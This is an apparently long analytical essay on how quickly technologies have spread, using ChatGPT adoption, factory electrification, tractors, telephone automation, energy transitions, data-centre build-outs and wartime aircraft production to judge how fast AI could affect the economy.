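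Electricity shows how a technology can reach a country long before it reaches most homes. Its average lag across countries is 49 years, counted from the opening of a power station in New York. The United States therefore had no lag, but electricity still took about four decades to reach 70% of American households. The two periods are similar in length only by coincidence, since the 49-year average measures how long countries waited for electricity to arrive, not how long they took to connect homes.

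Fink and colleagues state that advanced economies typically adopt technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average. This can be true only of older technologies. Personal computers had an average adoption lag of 14 years after their invention, so a country 20 years ahead of the average would have adopted them six years before they were invented.

Recent digital technologies reach followers so soon after leaders that arrival is no longer much of an obstacle for either group. Fink and colleagues report that more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States at launch, and that the American share fell to about 25% within a month. A forecast for the American economy therefore gains little from the 41-year average and requires records of how quickly use spread within a single country.

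### American households and ChatGPT

Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig charted the share of American households with electricity, telephones, microwaves and other products over the twentieth century. Telephones took about six decades to reach 70% of households. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) fits trend lines to the chart and compares them with the growth of ChatGPT.

The time a new product took to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years for products introduced around 1900 to about 17 years for those introduced around 2000. The speed-up came mainly after products had reached 10% of households. The trend in the time taken to reach 10% is slightly upward, and it is flat when the sample includes products that never reached 70%.

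If the lines are extended to 2022, a typical product of that year would be expected to reach 10% of households after about 8 years, 30% after 10.5, 50% after 12 and 70% after 13. Few households would have it after four years, and a large majority would have it after twenty.

ChatGPT grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using it weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months later. OpenAI reported only worldwide users, so Epoch AI assumed that the American share of users matched the American share of visits to the website. The same method puts daily use at 7.4% of Americans in March 2025. Even if the 10% estimate were double the true share, ChatGPT would still have been well ahead of the trend.

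The trend is less certain because Epoch AI kept only products that passed 70% of households, and the data end in 2005. A product from 1985 had only twenty years to qualify, compared with more than a century for one from 1900. Slow recent products are therefore missing, which would make the time to 70% seem to fall even if adoption had not sped up. The internet is also missing because it had not yet reached 70% in those data. Epoch AI acknowledges a selection bias but thinks it doesn't substantially change the conclusions. That seems right for the 10% comparison, since the gap between two years and eight is so large, but the expected 13 years to reach 70% deserves less confidence.

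ChatGPT is a selected case too. People compare it with older products because it succeeded so quickly. The comparison shows that one AI product could spread much faster than past household goods, but it doesn't show that AI products usually do.

The older figures are also hard to compare with the ChatGPT figures because they count households rather than people. A household has a telephone if any member does, so counting households usually gives a higher share. If 10% of people used ChatGPT and users were scattered at random among households of 2.5 people, about 23% of households would contain a user. Users probably live together more often than they would by chance, so the share would be between 10% and 23%. Correcting for this would make ChatGPT's rise look even faster.

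Other differences make the comparison unfairly favorable to ChatGPT. A family that wanted electricity had to have the house wired, and a washing machine was a large purchase. Most people could try ChatGPT for free on a computer or phone they already owned. Its lead was much smaller among products with the same advantage. Epoch AI names the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads as products that may have reached 100 million users even sooner. Neither is likely to noticeably affect national productivity figures, so gaining users quickly is weak evidence of economic importance.

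Even the number of users depends on who counts as a user. Fink and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023, but Epoch AI quotes figures of only 110 million users in January 2024. The first number probably includes many people who visited the site once or twice, and the second may be closer to a count of regular users. Adoption of telephones and refrigerators was less ambiguous, because a household that bought one usually kept it.

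How much people use ChatGPT is even harder to measure. Paying subscribers rose from 6 million in January 2024 to 20 million in April 2025, but total users rose faster, so the paying share fell from about 5.5% to 4%. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a fiftyfold increase in the amount of text passing through the company's systems between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of users had grown only about threefold, so Epoch AI infers that text per user may have risen as much as twentyfold. Some of that increase could come from longer answers or from companies that built the models into their own software.

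## Why factories, farms and telephone exchanges took decades to change

Counts of users measure how quickly people pick up a new tool, but not how long they take to reorganize their work around it. Economic historians have studied this slower process closely in American factories, farms and telephone exchanges. In all three, working machines were available decades before they did most of the work, and historians still disagree about why.

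### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors replaced this system in three steps.

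At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms, and people there worked the same way as before.

During the 1890s, some factory owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. They could switch off a group that nobody was using, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even the largest savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

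The last step, called unit drive, gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. Workers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move materials where belts had been in the way. Factories became brighter and cleaner, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were the owners' estimates, and early adopters probably had the most to gain, but the reported gains were far larger than any saving on coal.

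Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, became the usual method only in the 1920s. It was expensive because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines as a group. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines that they had always built for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines. Cheap electricity from power companies came later still. Factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

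Factory owners also had working equipment they didn't want to scrap. An owner building a new plant could design it around unit drive, but an owner with an old plant had to pay for the change and lose the remaining value of the shafts. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

The table gives Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with the productivity indexes rebased to 1899.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
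| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electricity's share rose by an average of 8 to 11 percentage points every four years, and by 53 points in the twenty years from 1909. A logistic curve through the first and last shares has a takeover time of about thirty years.

Homes were no further ahead in 1899, when only 3% had electric light. David (1990) remarks that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains came two decades later. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.1% a year between 1909 and 1919, then by 5.6% a year between 1919 and 1929. If manufacturing made up a quarter of the economy, that acceleration would have added about one percentage point a year to national productivity growth, enough to count as a broad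 economic effect. But Devine doesn't separate electricity's contribution from that of other improvements in those years, so electricity alone may not have had an effect that broad.

### Why farmers kept their horses

The debate about tractors is mainly over whether farmers should have bought them sooner. Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, compared the costs of tractors and horses in the Midwest's Corn Belt and concluded that nearly twice as many farmers should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. She argued that farmers held back because a tractor was a large purchase and they had trouble paying for it. During the Depression, two New Deal agencies made such investments more attractive, and the share of farmers with a tractor rose from 25% to 40%. On this account, a good machine was available, but obstacles that economists call frictions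 slowed its adoption.

Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* leaves such obstacles out of its model and attributes the slow adoption to the full costs of tractors and horses. Farmers in the model can rent whatever they need, and the predicted number of tractors stays close to the actual number from 1910 to 1960.

The two economists changed one assumption at a time to see which mattered most. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few, especially after 1940. Treating a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one made farmers seem slow to adopt, and the economists think earlier researchers made this mistake. They describe wages as the more important cause, though quality seems to matter at least as much in these experiments.

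The close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. They also used five-year averages of prices and wages, which they acknowledge partly stand in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out. After 1940, the number of horses falls considerably faster in the model than it did in reality.

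Horses may have survived partly because farmers already owned them. A farmer with healthy horses has a good reason to keep them until they are old, even if he would choose a tractor for a new farm. Olmstead and Rhode analysed the switch to tractors as a problem of replacing existing capital, and found that it happened much faster than people had generally thought.

Early tractors suited some farms better than others, though both sides of this debate treat the tractor as roughly the same machine for every farm. Early tractors could plough, but they sat too low and their wheels were too close together or too far apart to pass between rows of growing corn, so corn farmers still needed horses to weed their fields. Ploughing took about 60% of the power needed each year to grow wheat, according to White, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing. A tractor that could only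 plough replaced those extra horses, but the farmer still had to feed the rest.

In 1925 International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor that could do both jobs. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2016) used this change to test whether the design of earlier tractors had been holding farmers back, comparing more than a thousand Midwestern counties. From 1925 to 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of farmland planted with wheat, but the increase was unrelated to the share planted with corn. From 1930 to 1940 the pattern reversed, and tractor ownership grew faster in the corn counties. In Iowa, at the centre of the Corn Belt, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 29% to 55% in those ten years.

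The comparison holds after Gross controls for farm size, interest rates, mortgage debt and New Deal spending. He also doubts that a lack of credit was the main problem. Before 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car and 25% had a tractor, and both Ford and International Harvester offered loans to buyers. North and South Dakota were among the first states to adopt tractors, although their farmers were losing land to foreclosure at very high rates. A lack of credit could still have stopped some farmers from buying, but it doesn't explain why wheat farmers adopted tractors first.

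This evidence suggests that, at least in the Corn Belt in the 1920s, tractors spread slowly more because the machine was immature than because farmers were slow to change. The machine was immature partly because of manufacturers' decisions. International Harvester was working on a general-purpose tractor by 1919, but in 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, and only the company's president saved it. Ford, then the largest seller, seems to have had no such project. Gross estimates that tractor ownership in the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930 if tractors had spread as fast in corn areas as in wheat areas.

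Tractor design settled around 1938, and White considers the spread of tractors essentially complete by 1960. So even after manufacturers had solved the main technical problems, tractors took about another 22 years to spread. The Second World War caused some of that delay, because the government limited how many tractors companies could build. Small improvements to the tractor spread much faster. Rubber tyres came on sale for tractors in 1932 and had largely replaced steel wheels by 1938.

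### The telephone operator

Early telephone callers spoke to an operator, who connected their line to another by hand. By 1889, an inventor had found a way to do this mechanically. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced the last of its local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

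Few of the usual reasons for slow adoption applied to AT&T. It was a very large company with plenty of capital, it made its own equipment, and it was testing automatic switching in the early 1900s. Operators made up more than half of its staff by the 1920s, so the possible savings from automation were large. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, therefore look for the cause of the delay in the work itself.

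Connecting calls was a narrow task, but almost everything else at AT&T depended on it. The company had designed its equipment, prices, billing, accounts and customer service around operators. A machine that connected calls but didn't fit the billing system could have made the company worse off. AT&T had to adapt the machines and its business to each other, and Feigenbaum and Gross think this explains much of the delay before 1919.

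They give a different reason for the next sixty years. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers. A hundred customers can form 4,950 pairs, while ten thousand can form almost 50 million. Operators in big cities were struggling with this complexity, and machines took it off their hands. Operators in small towns could manage easily, so a machine there saved little and still had a high fixed cost. Automatic switching reached small exchanges only as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

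Regulation is unlikely to have caused all of AT&T's ninety-year delay, though it may have had some effect. As a regulated monopoly, the company may have had little reason to cut costs. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulators set prices to allow a certain return on capital, which rewarded AT&T for buying expensive equipment.

The middle of the transition was fairly quick. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation*, AT&T mechanised more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. That is an average of at least 10 percentage points every four years, almost the same pace as motors in factories and tractors in Iowa. The rates match partly by coincidence, because of which decades have data, but none of the three changes came close to finishing in four years, and all passed the halfway point within about twenty years of serious growth.

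A single telephone exchange could make the final changeover overnight, as Santa Catalina's did at midnight. The long delay came from preparing each exchange and waiting until the change was worth making.

Some important technologies needed far less preparation. Farmers could plant hybrid corn with the methods they already used, and its takeover time was only 4 to 12 years in the districts Griliches studied. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century, without much change in how doctors worked. They make the same distinction for AI. A bank can add a fraud-detection program to its existing payments system, but a shop that wanted to send customers goods before they ordered them would have to redesign its whole business.

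### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment is spending on the skills, equipment, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Examples include rearranging a factory for unit drive and changing AT&T's billing. Much of this spending produces things that national statistics don't count as output, such as a better floor plan or a trained workforce.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys a new technology and assigns 10 workers to reorganising the work for four years. The other 90 make 90 units a year, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. The reorganisation also produces valuable plans and skills, but the figures don't include them. From the fifth year, all 100 workers go back to production and make 110 units a year. Measured output per worker is now 10% above its original level. Because the statistics leave out the investment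 that produced this gain, they understate productivity at the start and overstate it later.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Feigenbaum and Gross note that it could explain why a major technology can take years to appear in productivity figures and then have a large effect.

The curve is longer for a whole economy because firms start at different times. Suppose every firm behaves like the one above, and a tenth of them begin each year for ten years.

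| Year | Firms still reorganising | Firms finished | National output per worker (100 = no change) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 96 |
| 6 | 40% | 20% | 98 |
| 8 | 40% | 40% | 100 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 102 |
| 14 | 0% | 100% | 110 |
| 20 | 0% | 100% | 110 |

The technology seems to have done harm after four years, but after twenty it has raised output per worker by 10%, so it would look like a failure in a four-year forecast and a success in a twenty-year one.

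This example also shows a weakness in defining broad economic effects by growth rates. Output per worker grows by about one percentage point a year in years 5, 6 and 7, which would meet the threshold of three years of faster growth. But at the end of year 7 it is still 1% lower than if nobody had adopted the technology. A forecaster who uses the threshold should therefore also check the level of productivity.

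The history of electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. Growth in output per hour slowed slightly as motors spread, from 1.4% a year in the 1890s to 1.3% in the 1900s and 1.1% in the 1910s. This dip is very small and could have many causes. Output per unit of capital fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919, which looks more like a J-curve, but it had fallen just as much in the previous twenty years, when few factories had motors. The sharp rise in both measures during the 1920s fits the theory better, but it also fits the simpler explanation that unit drive only became good and cheap enough in those years.

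The evidence from computers supports the theory more strongly. The economist Shane Greenstein found that the computers people were using were never more than six or seven years behind the best available. Businesses had fairly modern machines long before they gained much from them, so the slow spread of hardware can't explain the delay. The delay more likely came from the time and money needed to reorganise around computers.

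Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study of predictive analytics, software closely related to today's AI that makes forecasts from a company's data. Its effect on a firm's performance depended on the firm's production strategy, its other computer systems and how educated its workers were. This gives some further support to the claim that AI needs complementary investment, but it doesn't show whether productivity falls first, which is the more distinctive part of the J-curve.

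### Slow society or immature technology

A long delay can mean that people were slow to change or that the technology wasn't good enough yet, and these explanations have opposite implications for a very capable AI. If farmers waited mainly because early tractors were poor, an AI system that works well from the start could spread much faster than tractors did. If AT&T waited because it had to rebuild its whole business, a better machine would not have avoided most of the delay.

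The table compares delays counted from early and later stages of each technology.

| Change | Starting date | End date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motors supply 78% of factory drive | First use, 1883 | 1929 | 46 years |
| | Steam turbines lead in power generation, about 1917 | 1929 | 12 years |
| Tractors finish spreading | First petrol tractors on sale, 1902 | 1960 | 58 years |
| | Farmall, 1925 | 1960 | 35 years |
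| | Settled design, about 1938 | 1960 | 22 years |
| Machines handle over half of the telephone network | Invention, 1889 | 1940 | 51 years |
| | First AT&T dial telephones, 1919 | 1940 | 21 years |

Counting from when each technology matured cuts every delay by more than half. That may cut them too much, because historians choose these later dates with hindsight, often because adoption was already going well by then. By 1917, for example, electric motors already drove nearly half of factory machinery. The true delay after each technology became good enough was probably between the shorter and longer figures. Even the shortest figure is three times as long as a four-year forecast allows.

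New factories make it easier to separate the two explanations, because their owners had no old shafts to write off. If new factories also avoided unit drive, the problem was probably the technology or its price. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric wrote only that unit drive seemed to predominate in new equipment, and he still recommended group drive for many uses. This suggests that attachment to old buildings was only part of the reason for the delay, since engineers still had doubts about which system was better.

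Gross's study of tractors similarly compares wheat and corn farmers, who lived in the same region and bought from the same companies, so a slow society does not easily explain the difference in their adoption of tractors. For AT&T, comparing large and small exchanges within the company points to the economics of each exchange. Both comparisons fit better with delays from complementary investment, which takes time even when everyone wants the new technology, than with a simple dislike of change.

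Early tractors could do the heaviest work on a corn farm, but farmers still had to keep their horses. Similarly, an employer whose AI system handles 80% of a worker's tasks may have to keep the worker unless the company can move the remaining tasks to someone else. Moving them requires reorganisation, so the last few capabilities AI systems gain could matter more for when AI has its effect than the many gained earlier.

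Wages could also slow adoption. Rising farm wages encouraged farmers to buy tractors, but if AI lowered wages in the jobs it could do, employing people would cost less, and some employers would have less reason to adopt AI quickly.

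## How fast energy systems and data centres have been built

Britain's railways were a larger undertaking than its stationary steam engines but grew much faster, so the history of steam gives little support to the claim that larger changes take longer. Energy technologies as a group allow a better test, because power stations, car engines and light bulbs all have a capacity in watts. Researchers can therefore compare how large each technology eventually grew with how long its growth took.

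### Extent and duration

*Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) compares the extent of growth with its duration for eight technologies: oil refineries, coal, gas, nuclear and wind power, passenger jets, cars, and compact fluorescent light bulbs. For each technology, it fits a logistic curve to the running total of all capacity ever installed. The curve's ceiling, K, measures the extent of growth in megawatts, and the takeover time, Δt, measures its duration. The main comparison uses the region where each technology first spread, such as the United States for cars and Denmark for wind power.

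A megawatt added proportionally more to the world's energy system in 1920 than in 1990, because commercial energy supply grew sixteenfold over the twentieth century. The researchers therefore divided each K by total energy consumption at the midpoint of the curve. The resulting index means nothing by itself, but it puts technologies from different periods on the same scale. In practice the adjustment changes little, because K varies by a factor of hundreds or more between technologies, while energy consumption at the midpoints varies by less than a factor of ten, according to an earlier version of the study, *Growth dynamics of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2010).

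The best-fitting line through the eight points is

adjusted K = 25.74 × e^(0.15Δt)

and it accounts for 84% of the variation. Each extra year of growth goes with a final extent about 16% larger. A technology that ends up twice as large takes about 4.6 years longer to grow, and one that ends up ten times as large takes about 15 years longer. Growth that lasts twenty years reaches about 11 times the extent of growth that lasts four. With Wilson's slightly different earlier estimates, the ratio is 13.

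On this evidence, larger changes take longer, but much less than proportionally. Under the cost-of-hurry formula with a fixed yearly budget, a change ten times as large would take ten times as long. Energy industries probably expanded faster than this because their budgets grew as they did. A company that has built a hundred power stations has more engineers, factories and income than one that has just built its first.

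The four-year result is an extrapolation. Worldwide, takeover times ranged from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 years for cars, so even a takeover in 20 years would be near the fast end of the record.

The counting method may also explain part of the relation. The running total never subtracts scrapped equipment, so a car that replaces an old one counts as growth. Even if an industry sold the same number of cars every year, its total would keep growing over time. The sample is also small, and it leaves out technologies that were still growing exponentially, including solar power everywhere and wind power outside Denmark. The line is flatter when only coal, gas and nuclear power are included.

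The relation doesn't measure what a technology loses by growing faster, because it compares different technologies, each growing at its own pace. The closest alternative is to compare the same technology in two countries. According to Wilson, cars took over a century to go from 10% to 90% of their estimated ceiling in the United States and less than twenty years in Japan. But Japan began adopting cars on a large scale in the 1950s, when it had a finished product to copy, and in the 1990s the Japanese still owned only about as many cars per person as Americans had in the 1930s.

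Wilson and colleagues compared their finding with models of how the world might cut carbon emissions. Most of the technologies in the models grew more slowly than history would suggest, so the researchers didn't take their finding as a reason for pessimism. Nuclear power had a takeover time of more than 85 years in every scenario. This may be because the modellers set the limits on growth too low.

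### The years before growth begins

A takeover time starts when a technology has reached a tenth of its final extent. The formative phase comes before that, when engineers are still trying out designs and few people are buying. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured the length of this phase for sixteen technologies, counting from the start of continuous commercial production to the year when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology.

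The average was 22 years and the median 20. Catalytic cracking in oil refineries took 4 years and is the only one of these technologies that fits into a four-year forecast. Jet aircraft took 7 years, nuclear power 13, wind power 15, cars 23 and electric bicycles 35. Stationary steam engines took 85 years, and without them the average falls to about 18.

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of dates. Inventors built wind turbines for electricity in the 1890s, but Bento and Wilson start their main count almost a century later, when Danish companies began selling them in series. Using the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for every technology raises the average from 22 years to 75.

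Formative phases show no clear sign of getting shorter. This is more in line with Epoch AI's household figures, in which new products took about as long to reach 10% of American homes at the end of the twentieth century as at the beginning, than with the steep fall in adoption lags across countries. Those lags mostly measure how soon a technology reaches other countries.

Technologies that could directly replace an existing one had shorter formative phases. Jet aircraft could use existing airports, and wind turbines could feed existing grids. But Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies by judgement, and there are exceptions. Coal power, for example, had a formative phase of only 9 years, although they class it among the technologies that needed new infrastructure and institutions. Several of the shortest phases also began around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about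 price.

On a logistic curve, a technology takes a third of its takeover time to go from 2.5% to 10% of its ceiling. By this rough calculation, one with an average formative phase and a takeover time of twenty years would reach 90% of its ceiling about 49 years after commercial production began. The calculation mixes measures of adopters and capacity, so the exact figure means little. But a technology that will transform an energy system within four years has almost certainly completed its formative phase already.

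### Are energy transitions always slow?

Grubler (2012) reports in *Grand Designs* that worldwide shifts from one main energy source to another have typically had takeover times of 70 to 120 years. He gives several reasons, including the high cost of new equipment and the long life of existing equipment. Power stations and refineries last for decades, and railways and grids can last for a century.

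Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, questioned this view in *How long will it take?* (2016). He restated the case in *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016), using ten examples that together affected almost a billion people. Nine are rises from 1% to 25% of a market, and the tenth, in Ontario, is a fall from 25% to zero.

| Change | Years | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
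| Flex-fuel cars, Brazil | 1 | Share of new sales, not of cars on the road |
| Oil, Kuwait | 2 | Vast oilfield, about 280,000 people |
| Gas stoves, Indonesia | 3 | Government gave away stoves and cut kerosene subsidies |
| Combined heat and power, Denmark | 3 | District heating pipes already in place |
| Efficient lighting, Sweden | 7 | New parts for existing lights in workplaces |
| Improved cookstoves, China | 8 | Replaced an existing device |
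| Natural gas, Netherlands | 10 | Giant gas field discovered in 1959 |
| Nuclear power, France | 11 | State utility with standard reactor designs |
| End of coal power, Ontario | 11 | One province, closing five plants |
| Air conditioning, United States | 16 | Window units fitted existing homes |

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that Sovacool had measured his cases differently from the slow ones. He measured the time to reach 25% of the market, while historians usually measure the time to reach 50%. They say the lower threshold halves the times, so they double his figures. That correction is too large on their own preferred curve. If a technology eventually takes the whole market, going from 1% to 50% takes only 31% longer than going from 1% to 25%. Without Brazil and Kuwait, which they also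 exclude, Sovacool's cases would then take about 4 to 21 years, rather than the 6 to 32 that doubling gives. Either range is well below the 47 to 69 years of the European transitions they use for comparison.

Their criticism of the Brazilian case is much stronger. Flex-fuel cars made up 90% of new sales in 2009, but only 40% of registered cars a year later. The mix of cars on the road changes more slowly than the mix of new sales because owners keep the cars they have. American carmakers put catalytic converters in all new cars within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of cars on the road to have one, and twenty years for 98%.

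Grubler and colleagues also object that Sovacool leaves out the formative phase by counting from 1%, and that several of his cases are small markets that adopted a technology after others had developed it. He also picked successes such as Indonesia and China, which changed how households cook, while India has run many similar programmes without a comparable result.

The Dutch case is stronger evidence of rapid change, even though the Netherlands is a small country and gas was a proven fuel. Natural gas supplied less than 2% of the country's energy in 1959 and 50% in 1971. That passes the stricter threshold without any correction, and energy supply is a broader measure than sales of one product.

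Sovacool accepts that the measured length of a transition depends heavily on the starting date. Oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market, but nearly all of that growth came between 1900 and 1925, when its share rose from 2.4% to 24%. Sovacool and Geels later replied to critics in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions* (2016), calling for more attention to what speeds up diffusion, such as sudden falls in cost. This shifts the debate from how long transitions take to what kind of change is involved, on which the two sides are closer. Grubler and colleagues sort changes in transport by how much has to be built.

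| Type of change | Example | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New machine in an existing system | Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrade of an existing system | Treated sleepers (US), electrified track (USSR) | 26 years | 27 years |
| New system | Railway network | 54 years | 37 years, then 44 |
| Several linked systems | All transport infrastructure | 80 years | 80 years |

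The takeover times are very similar in two countries with opposite economic systems, so central planning evidently didn't remove whatever made the larger changes slow. Most of Sovacool's cases resemble the locomotives, in that a new device or fuel went into an existing system.

### France's nuclear programme

France is the best of the fast cases for studying a deadline because its government set one. In 1974, after the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan for 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000. Work began immediately on three sites.

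Nuclear power supplied 4% of French electricity in 1970, 10% in 1978 and almost 40% in 1982. Unless the share fell before the programme began in 1974, the first four years added at most six percentage points, some of which probably came from reactors begun before it. The next four years added almost 30. Because reactors generate no electricity until they are finished, this is roughly the pattern the chain-of-steps model predicts.

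By 1989 France had built 56 reactors in fifteen years, or nearly four a year. That was very fast, but the plan had called for about seven a year, and even in 1989 the country was well short of its target for 1985. Fouquet (2016), in *Historical energy transitions*, found no transition within a single sector that took less than thirty years, though the British policy institute Chatham House puts France's at around fifteen.

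Political commitment and money only partly explain why France could build nuclear plants quickly in the 1970s. Sovacool quotes an earlier study by Grubler, which credits centralised decisions, stable regulation, standard designs and a state-owned utility with enough engineers to manage construction itself. France had also founded its atomic energy agency in 1945 and started its first research reactor in 1948, so it had spent almost thirty years developing the skilled workforce it needed.

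This longer history may explain a discrepancy in Sovacool's figures. He dates the French transition to 1974–1982, a span of eight years, but says nuclear power's share took eleven years to rise from 1% to 25%. The share was already 4% in 1970, so a count from 1% has to begin before Messmer's plan.

### Solar power from a small base

Solar power took much longer to get started. Bell Labs made its silicon solar cell in 1954, but in 2000 solar and wind together still supplied less than 0.1% of the energy people used worldwide. Over the next ten years, annual investment in solar panels grew sixteenfold, and the share from solar and wind rose to just under 1%. Sovacool cites these figures to support the slow view, since a very fast-growing industry still contributed very little to the total.

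Wilson and colleagues describe a rule that Kramer and Haigh proposed in 2009. Under this rule, a new energy source grows by about 26% a year for two decades, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy, and then its growth becomes roughly linear. At 26% a year, output grows 2.5-fold in four years, about tenfold in ten and about a hundredfold in twenty. Solar and wind grew at close to this rate up to 2010.

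The rule is less helpful about the next stage, which matters more for the energy system. Sovacool, Geels and colleagues (2025), in *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions*, describe several low-carbon transitions as now accelerating. This can be true even if percentage growth is slowing. An industry that grows by 26% from 0.1% of world energy adds 0.026 percentage points in a year, while one that grows by 10% from 5% adds 0.5 points.

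### What money can speed up in a data centre

Building and upgrading AI data centres involves both fast and slow changes. Putting new chips into an existing hall is a fast one, like replacing a steam locomotive. Grubler notes that owners of computing and telecommunications equipment often scrap it before it wears out, which is rare in energy systems and allows faster turnover. Building a new hall on an existing grid takes more work. If the hall needs new transmission lines or a new power station, the work becomes an energy project, and the slower cases in this section are the better guide.

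Planned spending is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI computing will grow. Spending is a flow, like sales of flex-fuel cars, while working capacity is a stock. Suppose companies have 10 gigawatts of data centres and add 2 a year. If they double construction to 4 a year, they have 14 gigawatts after one year instead of 12, only 17% more. The difference is even smaller if some of the extra money goes on higher prices or on buildings that don't have power yet.

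When the steps of a project run in parallel, the slowest one determines when it finishes. In a hypothetical data centre project, the chips take one year to arrive, the building takes two, the transformers take three and the grid connection takes five, with all the work starting at once. The site opens after five years, even if the builders are paid to work at night and finish in one year. Gas turbines on the site could replace the grid connection, and if they arrived within three years, the site would open two years earlier. Getting the turbines even sooner wouldn't help unless the transformers also came sooner.

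A rich company can often shorten its wait by paying another buyer for a place in the queue, but this delays the other buyer's site. The total supply of turbines, transformers and memory chips rises only when manufacturers get more out of their factories or build new ones, and they may hesitate to build if they expect the boom to be short. Over four years, companies have to rely largely on factories and power stations that already exist or are under construction, but over twenty years they can build more of both if demand lasts and permits are granted.

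Watts are also a less reliable measure of AI than of electricity supply. Early steam engines turned about 1% of the energy in their coal into work, and engineers took a century to raise that to about 20%. If chips and software improve faster than that, the work AI systems do could grow much faster than the power they use, and a power shortage would limit AI less than the history of energy systems suggests. A shortage would still affect how heavily people use AI more than how soon they can get it, because a company can offer a new model to everyone with an internet connection long before it has the capacity to do a large share of their work.

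## What wartime and emergency programmes achieved in under five years

American factories made 143 military aircraft in January 1939 and 9,113 in March 1944, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). By contrast, motors, tractors and telephone exchanges took decades to spread under ordinary incentives. The aircraft programme and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 are the strongest evidence that people can make a large change in a few years if they are willing to pay for it.

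### American aircraft production

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, gives the yearly totals.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Weight compared with the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 2,141 | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 25 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 3.7 times |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 3.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 2.4 times |
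| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 1.5 times |

Aircraft production rose 45-fold by weight between early 1941 and late 1944, doubling about every nine months. By number of aircraft, it rose sixteenfold, doubling once a year. Weight is the better measure because the average plane became about three times as heavy over this period. The growth rate fell throughout, though by 1944 the government was already cutting its orders.

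Over the same four years, factory floor space grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold, so output per worker almost tripled. By these figures, most of the growth came from hiring, though the official history credits new production techniques above everything else. Those techniques did make the hiring possible, because assembly lines could use people with little training, while the old workshops had needed skilled mechanics to fit each plane together by hand.

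The American wartime aircraft programme cost about $45 billion. Aircraft production rose from $552 million in 1940, about 0.5% of national output, to $16.7 billion in 1944, about 7.5%. Total military spending peaked at around two-fifths of national output.

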